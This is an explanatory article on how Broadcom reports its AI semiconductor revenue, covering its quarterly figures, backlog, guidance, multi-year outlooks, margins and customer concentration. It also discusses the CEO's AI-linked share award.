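# Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue and earnings disclosures

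## What Broadcom sells to AI companies and how it reports it

Broadcom is an American company, based in Palo Alto, that designs semiconductors and sells infrastructure software. Chips brought in 58% of its revenue in fiscal 2025 and software the rest. AI companies buy two main kinds of hardware from it: custom processors, each designed with a single customer, and networking chips that connect thousands of processors into one machine. Broadcom reports the combined revenue from both each quarter as "AI semiconductor revenue". Since 2023 this has been one of the few regularly published figures on how fast AI companies are buying computing capacity. However, Broadcom defines the figure itself, and much of what its executives say about future sales is even less precisely defined.

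### Custom accelerators and the chips that connect them

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mainly the multiplication of large matrices, far faster than an ordinary processor can. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others sell to any buyer. A GPU has to be flexible because its maker cannot know which models the buyer will run on it. A custom accelerator, which Broadcom calls an XPU, is designed for one very large company that knows roughly what it will be computing for the next few years. The chip can leave out whatever that company's models do not need, which may save money and electricity. But it is less flexible, and the company has to maintain software for it and needs enormous volumes to recover the design cost. One example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google develops with Broadcom.

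The customer sets the specification for the chip. In its fiscal 2025 annual report, Broadcom (2025) describes its own part as a platform of technology and intellectual property for turning the customer's design into a working chip. The platform covers processor cores, high-bandwidth memory, circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, and advanced packaging that mounts these pieces close together as one component.

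Other companies do most of Broadcom's manufacturing. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom's contract manufacturers produced in fiscal 2025, and TSMC and several specialist firms handle most of the assembly and testing. Broadcom generally buys from them by purchase order, with no minimum quantities and no long-term claim on their capacity, and TSMC also supplies some of its competitors. XPU customers are therefore paying partly for Broadcom's ability to get chips made, and a weak quarter could reflect either limited manufacturing capacity or weak demand.

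Broadcom wins this work through competitive selections that the industry calls "design wins", which do not oblige the customer to buy anything. The customer can delay, cancel, or switch to a rival's chip or its own, and Broadcom may then be unable to sell the custom parts to anyone else.

Broadcom's AI networking products are Ethernet switches and routers, network interface cards, signal-processing devices and optical components, including lasers that Broadcom makes in its own factories. These are mostly standard products with many buyers, and they can link GPUs as well as XPUs. Some AI semiconductor revenue therefore comes from clusters whose accelerators Broadcom did not help design or make. The annual report also counts racks and complete systems built around XPUs as AI semiconductor products. Racks contain many components besides accelerators, so a shift towards selling racks would raise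 revenue per accelerator without adding computing power.

The term "AI networking" can mislead because Broadcom sorts its chips into five end markets and puts XPUs in the one called "Networking Connectivity". On the December 2024 earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan said that "AI networking" made up 76% of networking revenue, and Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis replied that he could not get the maths right. The number makes sense if it includes XPUs, as Tan's next sentence in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* suggests it did. Elsewhere, "AI networking" usually means only the parts that connect accelerators.

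Broadcom has disclosed its XPU customers gradually, at first without naming them. On that same call Tan spoke of three hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres) with chips in production and two more in development. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Posts Record Q4 as AI Growth Accelerates* reported five customers a year later. By March 2026 there were six, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic buys TPUs, so there are more customers than separate chip designs.

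### The fiscal calendar

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The first quarter covers roughly November to January. The third quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from 4 May to 2 August 2026, so "Q3 2026" covers roughly May, June and July. A forecast for "fiscal 2027" covers the year that began on 2 November 2026.

Most of Broadcom's fiscal years have 52 weeks, but fiscal 2024 had 53, with the extra week in the first quarter. In December 2024 Broadcom forecast that AI revenue in the next quarter would be 65% higher than a year earlier. Because the next quarter had 13 weeks and the year-earlier quarter had 14, the forecast implied that average weekly AI revenue would grow about 78%.

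### Where the figures appear

Broadcom publishes its results in a press release about a month after each quarter ends, and its executives hold a conference call with analysts the same day. The company also submits the release to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an exhibit to a Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events between regular filings. It did so with its December 2025 results (Broadcom, 2025). Under SEC rules, a company normally "furnishes" such a release instead of "filing" it, and furnishing carries less legal liability.

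After each earnings press release, Broadcom files a longer report with the SEC. It files a Form 10-Q with unaudited accounts for each of the first three quarters, such as the *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 1 February 2026. The Form 10-K covers the full year and contains the audited accounts. Broadcom filed its *Form 10-K* (2025) on 18 December 2025, a week after the press release with that year's results.

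Broadcom regularly reports AI semiconductor revenue only in the least formal of these channels. In the release of 2 September 2026, Broadcom (2026) gives the quarter's AI revenue, $16.7 billion, in a quotation from Tan. The financial tables below it divide revenue only into the two segments, semiconductors and infrastructure software. The forecast for next quarter's AI revenue is also in Tan's quotation, while the formal guidance covers only total revenue and operating margin.

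Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives no AI revenue figure in management's discussion of the results, the revenue note or the segment note. Broadcom attributes the rise in semiconductor revenue to strong demand for networking products, "primarily custom AI accelerators and AI networking products". In the revenue note, it says it considered the information in its earnings releases when deciding how to break down revenue. It chose to separate products from subscriptions and services, with a further split by region.

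No audited figure covers AI revenue on its own. The closest is revenue for the whole semiconductor segment, $36.9 billion in fiscal 2025, which is part of the accounts that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited. AI and non-AI chip sales must add up to that total, so Broadcom could not inflate the AI figure without shrinking the non-AI one. Broadcom itself decides which chip sales count as AI. XPUs clearly do, but switches are harder to classify because the annual report describes the networking range as suitable for both AI and other uses, and 48% of Broadcom's total revenue passes through distributors. The company has not published its rule for classifying switches.

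Broadcom gives most of the detail on its earnings call, including customer numbers, cluster sizes and expectations for later years. The call is also the hardest source to quote exactly. Broadcom keeps the audio online for one year, after which most readers depend on third-party transcripts. MarketBeat's transcript of the December 2024 call renders "SAM", an abbreviation central to the discussion, as "SEM" and once as "SEND".

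### When AI became a separate line

Broadcom's separate AI figures go back to 2023, and on the December 2024 call Tan measured growth from fiscal 2023. Until that call, the company organised its quarterly commentary mainly by end market, with AI as one theme within it. Tan said on the call that the AI business would soon outgrow the rest of the semiconductor business, and that Broadcom would "now shift to guiding our semiconductor business by AI and non AI revenue segments". The call also included the first such forecast, for the quarter from November 2024 to early February 2025.

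Tan was using "segments" loosely. In accounting, a segment is a part of the business for which a company must publish separate results, including profit. Broadcom's annual report a year later still listed only two segments, so the company regularly reports sales of AI chips but no audited profit figure for them.

### From orders to addressable markets

Revenue is the firmest of Broadcom's disclosures because it covers completed sales. The company books it when control of the goods passes to the buyer, which for most of its products happens in Penang, Malaysia, so a chip can count as revenue before it reaches a data centre. The other terms describe future sales, and range from orders already received to little more than a view of the market.

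Backlog is the value of orders that customers have placed and Broadcom has not yet delivered. Bookings are the new orders in a given period. Backlog at the end of a quarter equals backlog at the start, plus bookings, minus deliveries and cancellations. Bookings don't show when orders will be delivered, so a backlog figure is hard to use without a delivery period. The $73 billion AI backlog that Broadcom announced in December 2025 had a delivery period of 18 months and covered switches, lasers and signal processors as well as XPUs. The company's software backlog was also $73 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, so the two are easy to confuse.

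Neither backlog is audited, so readers have to take Broadcom's word for the size of the AI backlog. The closest figure in the audited accounts is "remaining performance obligations", the firmly committed part of certain multi-year contracts, which Broadcom put at about $33.3 billion for both segments together on 2 November 2025. Much of the gap between that and $146 billion may come from the definition, which excludes contracts with an original term of a year or less, and software and service contracts that the customer may end at will. Broadcom's annual report also lists the risk that AI customers cancel, reduce or delay their orders, or cannot pay for them.

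Guidance is the company's published forecast for the next quarter. It is less firm than an order because it doesn't commit any customer to buy, but it may be more useful in practice. Much of what Broadcom will deliver within three months is presumably already in production, and the next earnings release shows whether the forecast was right.

An outlook is a looser statement about a year or more ahead, usually made on a call. It can be a dollar figure or only a direction, as when Tan said in December 2025 that he expected AI revenue "to continue to accelerate" in 2026. Broadcom does not make this distinction in its releases, which print the quarterly guidance under the heading "Business Outlook".

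Serviceable addressable market (SAM), the total spending for which a company could compete, is the least firm of these measures. In December 2024 Tan put the SAM for XPUs and AI networking at $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027. When an analyst asked what the range included, Tan stressed that it was an opportunity, not revenue, and that it covered only three customers. Another analyst, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan, noted that Broadcom was giving no AI forecast for fiscal 2025. Investors therefore had a forecast for the coming quarter and a market size for fiscal 2027, almost two years away, but no figure for the time between.

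Guidance, outlooks and SAM estimates all come with a legal caution. In the September 2026 release, Broadcom cites the "safe harbour" provisions in Section 27A of the Securities Act and Section 21E of the Securities Exchange Act. Under these provisions, investors who sue over a forecast generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Broadcom describes the guidance as "only an estimate of what the Company believes is realizable" on the date of the release and accepts no duty to update it. On the December 2024 call, the head of investor relations began by referring listeners to the written risk factors, which extends the protection to spoken remarks.

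The safe harbour does not cover statements about the past. Tan's figure for last quarter's AI revenue is a statement of fact, though unaudited, so Broadcom can be sued over it. The same is true of a backlog figure for a past date. Broadcom's own accounts include an example. Shareholders of VMware, the software firm that Broadcom bought in 2023, had sued over allegedly misleading statements about VMware's backlog between 2018 and 2020. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and the court approved a settlement in March 2025.

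### Why people who track AI progress read these reports

Computing capacity is one of the main inputs to AI progress, but the companies that own most of it rarely publish how many accelerators they have. Outsiders can follow GPU purchases through Nvidia's accounts. TPUs that Google orders for its own data centres appear as revenue for its suppliers, and Broadcom is the supplier that reports custom accelerators and their networking as a separate line each quarter. Chips have to be installed and supplied with power before they can train or run a model, so Broadcom's sales tend to come before the capacity is available, and its guidance and backlog come earlier still. The next release, due on 9 December 2026, will cover August to October and should include a forecast that runs to about the end of January.

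## Reported AI revenue since 2023

Broadcom (2024) reported in December that its AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion, up 220% from $3.8 billion the year before. This revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025 and $35.9 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. If the fourth quarter matched Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion, the fiscal 2026 total was $57.6 billion, almost three times that of fiscal 2025.

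| Quarter | Ended | AI revenue ($bn) | Growth on the year | Guidance three months earlier ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 FY2024 | 4 Feb 2024 | 2.3 | about 300% | full year only |
| Q2 FY2024 | 5 May 2024 | about 3.1 | – | full year only |
| Q3 FY2024 | 4 Aug 2024 | about 3.1 | – | full year only |
| Q4 FY2024 | 3 Nov 2024 | 3.7 | 150% | over 3.5 |
| Q1 FY2025 | 2 Feb 2025 | 4.1 | 77% | 3.8 |
| Q2 FY2025 | 4 May 2025 | over 4.4 | 46% | 4.4 |
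| Q3 FY2025 | 3 Aug 2025 | 5.2 | 63% | 5.1 |
| Q4 FY2025 | 2 Nov 2025 | 6.5 | 74% | 6.2 |
| Q1 FY2026 | 1 Feb 2026 | 8.4 | 106% | 8.2 |
| Q2 FY2026 | 3 May 2026 | 10.8 | 143% | 10.7 |
| Q3 FY2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 16.7 | 221% | 16.0 |
| Q4 FY2026 | 1 Nov 2026 | due 9 Dec 2026 | 236% if on forecast | 21.7 |

The early rows are patchy because Broadcom was absorbing VMware in fiscal 2024 and forecast only the full year. Tan resumed quarterly guidance on the September 2024 call, transcribed in The Motley Fool's *Broadcom (AVGO) Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The first-quarter figure comes from Futurum Group's *Broadcom’s Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Analysis*. The second-quarter figure is the annual total minus the other three quarters. It is consistent with Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya's remark on the September call that AI revenue had been roughly flat from the second quarter to the third.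 A similar subtraction gives about $1.7 billion for the middle two quarters of fiscal 2023 combined, so AI revenue in mid-2024 was about three and a half times its level a year earlier.

Broadcom (2025) gave the growth rate of its AI revenue in its release for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025, but no dollar amount. The $6.5 billion figure for that quarter comes from *Broadcom Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a summary of the call held the same day as the release.

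Year-over-year growth slowed until the quarter to May 2025 and has sped up in every quarter since. The slowdown was sharper than the table suggests, because the quarter to February 2025 was a week shorter than the year-earlier quarter. Broadcom (2025) reported 77% growth for that quarter, but average weekly revenue grew about 91%. In June 2025, Broadcom (2025) forecast that revenue would rise from the previous quarter for the tenth time in a row. The ten quarters include the summer of 2024, when any increase was too small to show in figures rounded to $0.1 billion.

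Broadcom decides which chips count as AI, so relabelling could account for some of the growth in its reported AI revenue. In the quarter to August 2026, semiconductor revenue excluding AI was $4.1 billion. A year earlier it was $4.0 billion, according to *Broadcom Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Total semiconductor revenue grew by $11.7 billion over that year and AI revenue by $11.5 billion, so relabelling could explain only a small part of the growth unless sales of non-AI chips also rose sharply and were counted as AI.

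In December 2024 Tan said that non-AI chip sales had bottomed out at $17.8 billion in fiscal 2024 and would recover at a mid-single-digit rate. Instead they fell to about $16.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom may have reclassified some products as AI, but a slow recovery would explain the shortfall just as well.

The amount customers owe Broadcom has also grown relative to its sales. It equaled 29 days of sales at the end of fiscal 2024, according to chief financial officer Kirsten Spears in *AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, and about 42 days in August 2026 by the same calculation. Broadcom may be giving customers longer to pay, or its fast growth may only mean that more of its sales come late in the quarter.

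### Results against guidance

Broadcom's AI revenue has met or exceeded its guidance in all eight reported quarters for which the company gave an AI forecast. It exceeded guidance by about 3.5% on average, ranging from almost nothing in the quarter ending May 2025 to about 8% in the previous quarter. The full-year forecast for fiscal 2024 was also too low. Broadcom raised it from over $11 billion to $12 billion with one quarter left, and AI revenue for the year was $12.2 billion.

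Broadcom's guidance has erred only on the low side, which suggests that it is closer to a floor than to a central estimate. This is common among listed companies because investors usually punish a miss more than they reward an equally large beat. If the pattern holds, revenue for the quarter ending 1 November 2026 will be between $21.7 billion and $23.4 billion, averaging $22.5 billion. A result of exactly $21.7 billion would match the guidance but would be weak compared with Broadcom's past results against its guidance.

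However, demand was rising during these eight quarters, so they don't show how accurate Broadcom's guidance would be if a large customer cut its orders.

In June 2026 Broadcom (2026) forecast $16.0 billion of AI revenue and $29.4 billion of total revenue, which left $13.4 billion for everything else. In the latest results, AI revenue was $0.7 billion above forecast but total revenue was only $0.2 billion above, so revenue from the rest of the company was about $0.5 billion below forecast.

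### How fast revenue is doubling

Growth rates over different periods are easier to compare as doubling times. If revenue grows at a steady rate, then:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later revenue ÷ earlier revenue)

Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue grew from $3.7 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, or 1.76 times as much. At that rate, revenue doubles in about 15 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.76). From the third quarter of fiscal 2025 to the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it grew from $5.2 billion to $16.7 billion, or 3.21 times as much, which is a doubling time of about 7 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.21).

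The 7-month doubling time depends heavily on a single quarter. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $8.4 billion, up 29% from the previous quarter. Revenue grew another 29% in the second quarter and 54% in the third, and the guidance for the fourth implies growth of 30%. Steady growth of 30% a quarter gives a doubling time of about 8 months, which probably describes the recent pace better than the 5 months implied by the third quarter alone.

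Broadcom said in December 2025 that its AI revenue had grown more than tenfold in 11 quarters. Tenfold growth in 33 months means doubling about every 10 months. Revenue grew more slowly than that in fiscal 2025 and has grown faster in fiscal 2026. These figures are not forecasts. Broadcom bases its statements about fiscal 2027 and 2028 on orders and customer plans.

### XPUs and networking

Broadcom gives the split between XPUs and networking on its earnings calls, usually as a rounded percentage. Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and 27% in the third. Applied to total AI revenue, these shares give networking sales of about $4.3 billion in the second quarter and $4.5 billion in the third, and XPU sales of about $6.5 billion and $12.2 billion. XPUs therefore accounted for nearly all of the third quarter's growth.

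Tan put the split of AI revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 at two-thirds compute (XPUs) and one-third networking, or about $2.1 billion and $1.0 billion. A year later XPUs were 65% of AI revenue, or $3.4 billion, against $1.8 billion for networking. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, XPU sales were up 3.6 times from a year earlier and networking sales 2.5 times. Networking's share fell over that year because XPU sales grew faster, even though networking sales also rose.

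The revenue split between XPUs and networking shifts partly because the two ramp up at different times. In December 2024, Tan expected networking to stay strong in the first half of fiscal 2025 and a new generation of XPUs to reach volume production in the second half. The results fit that order. Broadcom credited AI networking for its growth in the quarter to May 2025, and in September Broadcom (2025) listed custom accelerators first among the reasons for its record revenue. A similar product change may explain the XPU jump in 2026, but the revenue split isn't enough to confirm it.

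### Why revenue is not computing capacity

Broadcom's AI revenue can triple without a tripling of the computing capacity it sells, because revenue depends on both the number of products sold and their average price. Broadcom does not regularly publish either figure.

Chip prices have been rising. XPU revenue in August 2026 was 3.6 times its level a year earlier. If the average price had risen by 50% over that year (an invented figure, for illustration), Broadcom would have shipped 2.4 times as many chips. But a newer chip usually does more computation than the one it replaces, so a count of chips would understate the growth in capacity. Converting revenue into computing capacity requires the price and performance of each generation, and for XPUs both are largely private. Conversions into dollars per gigawatt have the same problem.

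Memory prices also affect Broadcom's revenue. An XPU package contains high-bandwidth memory, which Broadcom buys from other companies, and Broadcom passes the cost on in the XPU's price. When memory becomes more expensive, revenue rises even if the customer gets the same chip. Suppose an XPU sells for $10,000 and costs $4,000 to make, including the memory. If the memory cost rises by $2,000 and Broadcom passes on exactly that amount, the price becomes $12,000. Revenue has risen 20% with no extra computing capacity, and Broadcom still makes $6,000 on the chip.

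Networking revenue is less closely tied to XPU capacity because part of it comes from GPU clusters. Adding all of Broadcom's AI revenue to Nvidia's does not count any sale twice, but dividing all of it by the price of an XPU would greatly overestimate the number of XPUs. In December 2024, Tan estimated that networking would make up 15% to 20% of spending in the very large XPU clusters his customers planned. Networking's actual share of Broadcom's AI revenue has been well above that, as one would expect if a good part of it goes into other companies' clusters, though today's smaller XPU clusters may also spend a different share on networking.

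### Gross margin as a clue

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. In the example above, it falls from 60% to 50% even though Broadcom's profit per chip is unchanged. A falling gross margin can therefore be a sign that costs passed on to customers are inflating revenue, but it can also mean that Broadcom is selling more of its lower-margin products.

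Broadcom's adjusted gross margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the amortisation of acquired assets, fell from 77.1% in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 to 75.0% in the third. The company expects it to fall to about 73%. XPUs have been lowering the margin for some time. In late 2024 Spears reported a gross margin of about 67% for the semiconductor segment, down 2.2 percentage points from a year earlier, and attributed the fall mainly to a larger share of XPUs.

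Software has a much higher gross margin than chips (91% at the time), so the company-wide margin also depends on how fast software grows relative to chips. Software's share of revenue fell from 32% to 30% between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026. If its margin was still 91%, that shift explains about 0.6 points of the 2.1-point fall in the company-wide margin, and the other 1.5 points came from the chip business, where XPU sales nearly doubled. On the same assumption, the extra chip revenue in the third quarter had a gross margin of about 63%, compared with about 70% for chip sales in the second quarter. These figures can't separate the effect of a higher share of XPUs in chip sales from that of more expensive memory, but either would make some of the added revenue less profitable than earlier sales.

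Broadcom's management responds to worries about gross margin by saying that operating margin, the share of revenue left after production, research, sales and administrative costs, is what matters. This is a reasonable answer for shareholders. Over the year to the third quarter of fiscal 2026, adjusted gross margin fell by more than three percentage points, but adjusted operating margin rose from 65.5% to 67.9% because revenue grew 86% while adjusted operating expenses rose only from $2.0 billion to $2.1 billion. Broadcom expects an operating margin of 66% in the fourth quarter, which it describes as flat from a year earlier, although it is about two points below the third quarter.

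Gross margin remains more useful than operating margin for estimating computing capacity from the revenue figures. Operating margin can hold steady simply because Broadcom does not need many more engineers to ship twice as many chips, so it does not help to separate added computing capacity from costlier memory.

### Broadcom beside Nvidia

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to 26 October 2025, nearly eight times Broadcom's AI revenue for the quarter that ended a week later. Broadcom's AI revenue grew to $16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2026, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the October 2025 quarter.

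The ratio of Nvidia's revenue to Broadcom's probably overstates the gap in computing capacity. Nvidia designs its accelerators and includes the cost of that work in their price. An XPU customer such as Google does part of the design with its own engineers, whose salaries aren't part of Broadcom's revenue, so a dollar spent on XPUs may well buy more computing than one spent on GPUs.

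## Orders, backlog and multi-year revenue outlooks

Orders show demand earlier than revenue does. In December 2025 Tan said Broadcom's lead time was six months to a year, depending on the product, so customers had probably ordered much of the hardware behind the August 2026 results by the start of 2026. But Broadcom discloses orders irregularly and has changed what it counts from one call to another.

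### Orders from single customers

On 4 September 2025 Tan announced that a fourth XPU customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks, but he did not name the customer (Alpha Spread, *Q3-2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Three months later he identified it as Anthropic (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Many investors had assumed it was OpenAI. Anthropic had ordered racks of Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, and had since placed another order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

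The order came from Anthropic, not from OpenAI as had been guessed, and was for more of a chip that Google already used. An order from OpenAI would have meant that a new chip design was about to enter mass production.

In December, Tan also reported a $1 billion order from a fifth customer but would not say whether it was OpenAI. By June 2026, the two XPU customers that Broadcom still does not name had placed purchase orders totalling $6 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

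Tan has not given an exact value for orders from Google, Broadcom's longest-standing XPU customer. The two companies announced a long-term supply agreement in April 2026, and Tan said only that Google had committed to a "very substantial dollar amount". In September he spoke of tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year.

### The $73 billion backlog

Broadcom's company-wide backlog grew from $110 billion in September 2025 to $162 billion in December. The December total included $73 billion for AI and $73 billion for software, leaving about $16 billion for other chips. Tan estimated that about $20 billion of the AI backlog was for products other than XPUs, which leaves about $53 billion for XPUs. Anthropic's $21 billion in orders made up about 40% of that if Broadcom had not yet delivered any of them.

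Tan expected to deliver the $73 billion over 18 months, or six quarters. The first four of those quarters made up fiscal 2026. Their AI revenue comes to about $57.6 billion if the last one matched guidance, which is 79% of the backlog figure with two quarters left. Even if revenue then stayed flat at $21.7 billion a quarter, the total would pass $73 billion by the end of January 2027 and reach about $101 billion by early May. (The count starts slightly early, because the first quarter was already five weeks old when Tan gave the figure.)

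A total well above $73 billion would fit what Tan told analysts at the time. He described the backlog as "a minimum revenue" for the six quarters, because customers could still place orders for delivery in the later quarters. With lead times of six months to a year, customers have already placed most of their orders for the next quarter or two, but far fewer of their orders for later quarters.

Some analysts spread the $73 billion evenly over six quarters. On the December call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America calculated that this meant a little over $50 billion for fiscal 2026. An exactly even spread gives $12.2 billion a quarter and $48.7 billion for the year. Revenue was well below $12.2 billion in the first quarter and far above it by the third, and the year's total will probably be about $9 billion higher than the even spread implied. JPMorgan's Harlan Sur pointed out the error on the June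 call.

Broadcom's AI revenue could pass $73 billion even if customers cancelled some of the orders in its December backlog, because revenue also includes orders placed later.

### Bookings in 2026

In the quarter to May 2026, Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders and shipped $10.8 billion. Unless customers cancelled some orders, the AI backlog grew by at least $19 billion in three months. Tan gave no new backlog total. When Sur suggested that the backlog for the six quarters to the end of fiscal 2027 might be $200 billion or more, Tan answered with a revenue outlook. Broadcom's latest figures put revenue for those six quarters at about $153 billion. On the September call, executives gave neither a backlog nor a bookings figure for AI.

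Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked in June why bookings were so far ahead of shipments. Tan replied that customers were ordering early because they had to line up wafers, memory, power and buildings. The orders were not for immediate delivery, and some of the delivery dates were only hoped for. Tan added that Broadcom could now see demand into 2028, compared with only 2027 three months earlier.

Bookings may be nearly three times shipments partly because customers are ordering earlier, so revenue won't necessarily triple soon. In past chip shortages, buyers ordered the same part from several suppliers and later cancelled the surplus. That is harder with an XPU, which only one company can supply, but a customer can still order more than it will be able to install.

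### From systems to chips

It is also unclear whether Broadcom is delivering what Anthropic originally ordered. In December 2025 Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether the product was an XPU or a rack. Tan called it "a system sale", with Broadcom responsible for the whole rack. Spears warned that shipping more systems in the second half of fiscal 2026 would lower gross margin, because Broadcom would pass through the cost of more components made by other companies.

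Six months later, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked about racks again. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan said, and Spears agreed that Broadcom was in the chip business only. Neither explained the change or said how it affected the $21 billion of orders.

If Broadcom switched from selling racks to selling chips, its order book would shrink even if demand stayed the same. Suppose Broadcom's own chips make up 60% of the price of a rack (an invented figure). A $21 billion order for racks would then become $12.6 billion of chip revenue for the same number of accelerators. If something like this happened, part of the $73 billion December backlog will never become Broadcom revenue, and the 79% understates how strong fiscal 2026 was relative to that backlog.

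Racks may yet return. In September Tan said that customers mostly ask for chips but sometimes want whole racks.

### Outlooks for fiscal 2026 to 2028

| Fiscal year | When Broadcom gave the outlook | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | June 2025 | growth of 50–60%, or about $30–32bn |
| 2026 | September 2025 | growth faster than 50–60% |
| 2026 | June 2026 | $56bn |
| 2026 | September 2026 | $58bn |
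| 2027 | March 2026, repeated in June | over $100bn |
| 2027 | September 2026 | about $115bn |
| 2028 | September 2026 | about $230bn |

Tan's first outlook for fiscal 2026 was only that growth would mirror that of fiscal 2025. Revenue for the year will probably be nearly twice what that implied. Most of the latest increase in the outlook, from $56 billion to $58 billion, was already implied in June, when Tan also said that second-half revenue would be double the first half's $19.2 billion, for a total of $57.6 billion.

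In the September outlook, AI revenue doubles every 12 months, compared with about every eight months recently. Starting from $21.7 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, revenue would have to grow by only about 12% a quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, down from 30% in the latest quarterly guidance. Growth would then have to rise to about 23% a quarter to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028. One explanation for this odd pattern is that deliveries in 2027 will come mostly late in the year, as Tan indicated in June. Another is that the $115 billion figure is cautious.

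Tan encouraged the second reading. "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number," he told Moore, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript of the September call. He said that Broadcom tried to be conservative and that demand exceeded its fiscal 2027 outlook.

Tan gave two reasons for not raising the outlook further. The first was supply. Broadcom has secured enough for $115 billion and $230 billion, and would raise the outlook if it could get more. Advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates (the bases on which chips are mounted) are scarce, and Broadcom plans to start making substrates in Singapore in fiscal 2027. The second was customers' readiness. Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would have the buildings and power to deploy the chips on schedule.

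Tan did not say what "secured" means. In June he had said that supply was in place for 2026 and 2027 and that Broadcom was still working on 2028, so the company must have arranged the rest over the summer. In fiscal 2025 Broadcom bought mostly by purchase order, though it may have signed firmer contracts since then.

He expressed "a pretty high degree of confidence" in the two-year total, which he rounded to $350 billion. Statementdog's transcript quotes him as saying Broadcom "won't" ship that amount, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) has "will", which is clearly right because the two annual figures add up to $345 billion.

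Tan also expects earnings of more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028, which SiliconANGLE misreported as fiscal 2027. This target follows from the revenue outlook, so it is not separate evidence for that outlook. If AI revenue is $230 billion, sales of software and other chips stay at their current level, and the operating margin is 66%, earnings after interest and tax come to about $31 a share.

Amie Thuener, who succeeded Spears as chief financial officer in June 2026, said Broadcom does not intend to update the outlook every quarter. An unchanged outlook on 9 December would therefore be weak evidence about demand.

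### Tan's share award

The board's AI revenue targets from a year earlier look low compared with this outlook. Broadcom disclosed in a September 2025 Form 8-K that its independent directors had granted Tan shares that depend on "challenging AI-related revenue targets" from fiscal 2028 through fiscal 2030, and on his staying for that whole period. In its 2026 proxy statement, Broadcom says the board made the award to extend his leadership through fiscal 2030.

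The standard payout is 610,521 shares, according to *Broadcom Ties CEO Fortune to Explosive AI Revenue Targets*. Tan gets nothing if AI revenue does not exceed $60 billion, and three times the standard payout if it exceeds $120 billion in any four consecutive quarters. Digitimes (2025), citing Bloomberg, put the threshold for the standard payout at $90 billion.

Broadcom probably came close to the award's $60 billion minimum in fiscal 2026, two years before the award period begins. Its outlook for fiscal 2027 is just short of the top threshold, and its outlook for fiscal 2028 is nearly double that threshold. If the fiscal 2028 outlook is right, Tan will qualify for the maximum award in the first of the three years, provided he stays for the other two. The maximum would be worth roughly $660 million at the share price of about $360 after the September results.

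Directors may set pay targets below what they expect, so the thresholds are not forecasts. But a board expecting $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would be very unlikely to set the top threshold at $120 billion. The award also gives Tan a personal interest in how much revenue counts as AI. The classification of a few switches could affect his award if AI revenue were close to $120 billion, but not if it were $230 billion.

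### Why shares fell after record results

Outside forecasts were also low. In December 2024, Bank of America projected that Broadcom's AI revenue would reach $30 billion by 2027, about half of the company's probable AI revenue in fiscal 2026. The new outlook for fiscal 2027 is larger than the whole $60 billion to $90 billion market that Tan described that month for three customers.

Investors soon came to expect much more. Broadcom's shares rose about 24% the day after the December 2024 report, but fell about 11% after the December 2025 report and about 14% after the June 2026 report, which Value the Markets covered in *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO) Posts Record AI Revenue, Shares Fall*. In September 2026, with AI revenue at a record as in the three earlier reports, the shares slipped about 1% in after-hours trading.

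A share price already includes the growth that investors expect, so it moves when a report differs from those expectations. If investors are counting on $110 billion next year and the company repeats "over $100 billion", the shares can fall even though revenue has tripled. Something like this probably happened in June, when Broadcom left its fiscal 2027 outlook unchanged and forecast a three-point drop in gross margin. Sur asked why the $56 billion for fiscal 2026 wasn't over $60 billion. In December 2025, Broadcom had given a similar warning about margins and a backlog figure that seemed to imply only about $50 billion for the coming year.

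The September outlook was much higher than the June one but didn't lift the shares. INDmoney (2026) argued that the surprise was too small to settle doubts about margins, execution and valuation. CRN reported that the forecast seemed conservative to some analysts on the call.

These falls were poor predictors of orders for computing capacity. Year-over-year growth in AI revenue sped up in the quarter after each of the December 2025 and June 2026 reports.

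### Dependence on a few customers

Tan said in September that four of Broadcom's six XPU customers are "simply going to be huge". He expects Anthropic to be the largest in fiscal 2027 and 2028, with OpenAI second in 2028. A change of plan at either company could therefore eliminate much of the projected revenue. Both need outside financing, whereas Tan says the other four customers can fund their own spending.

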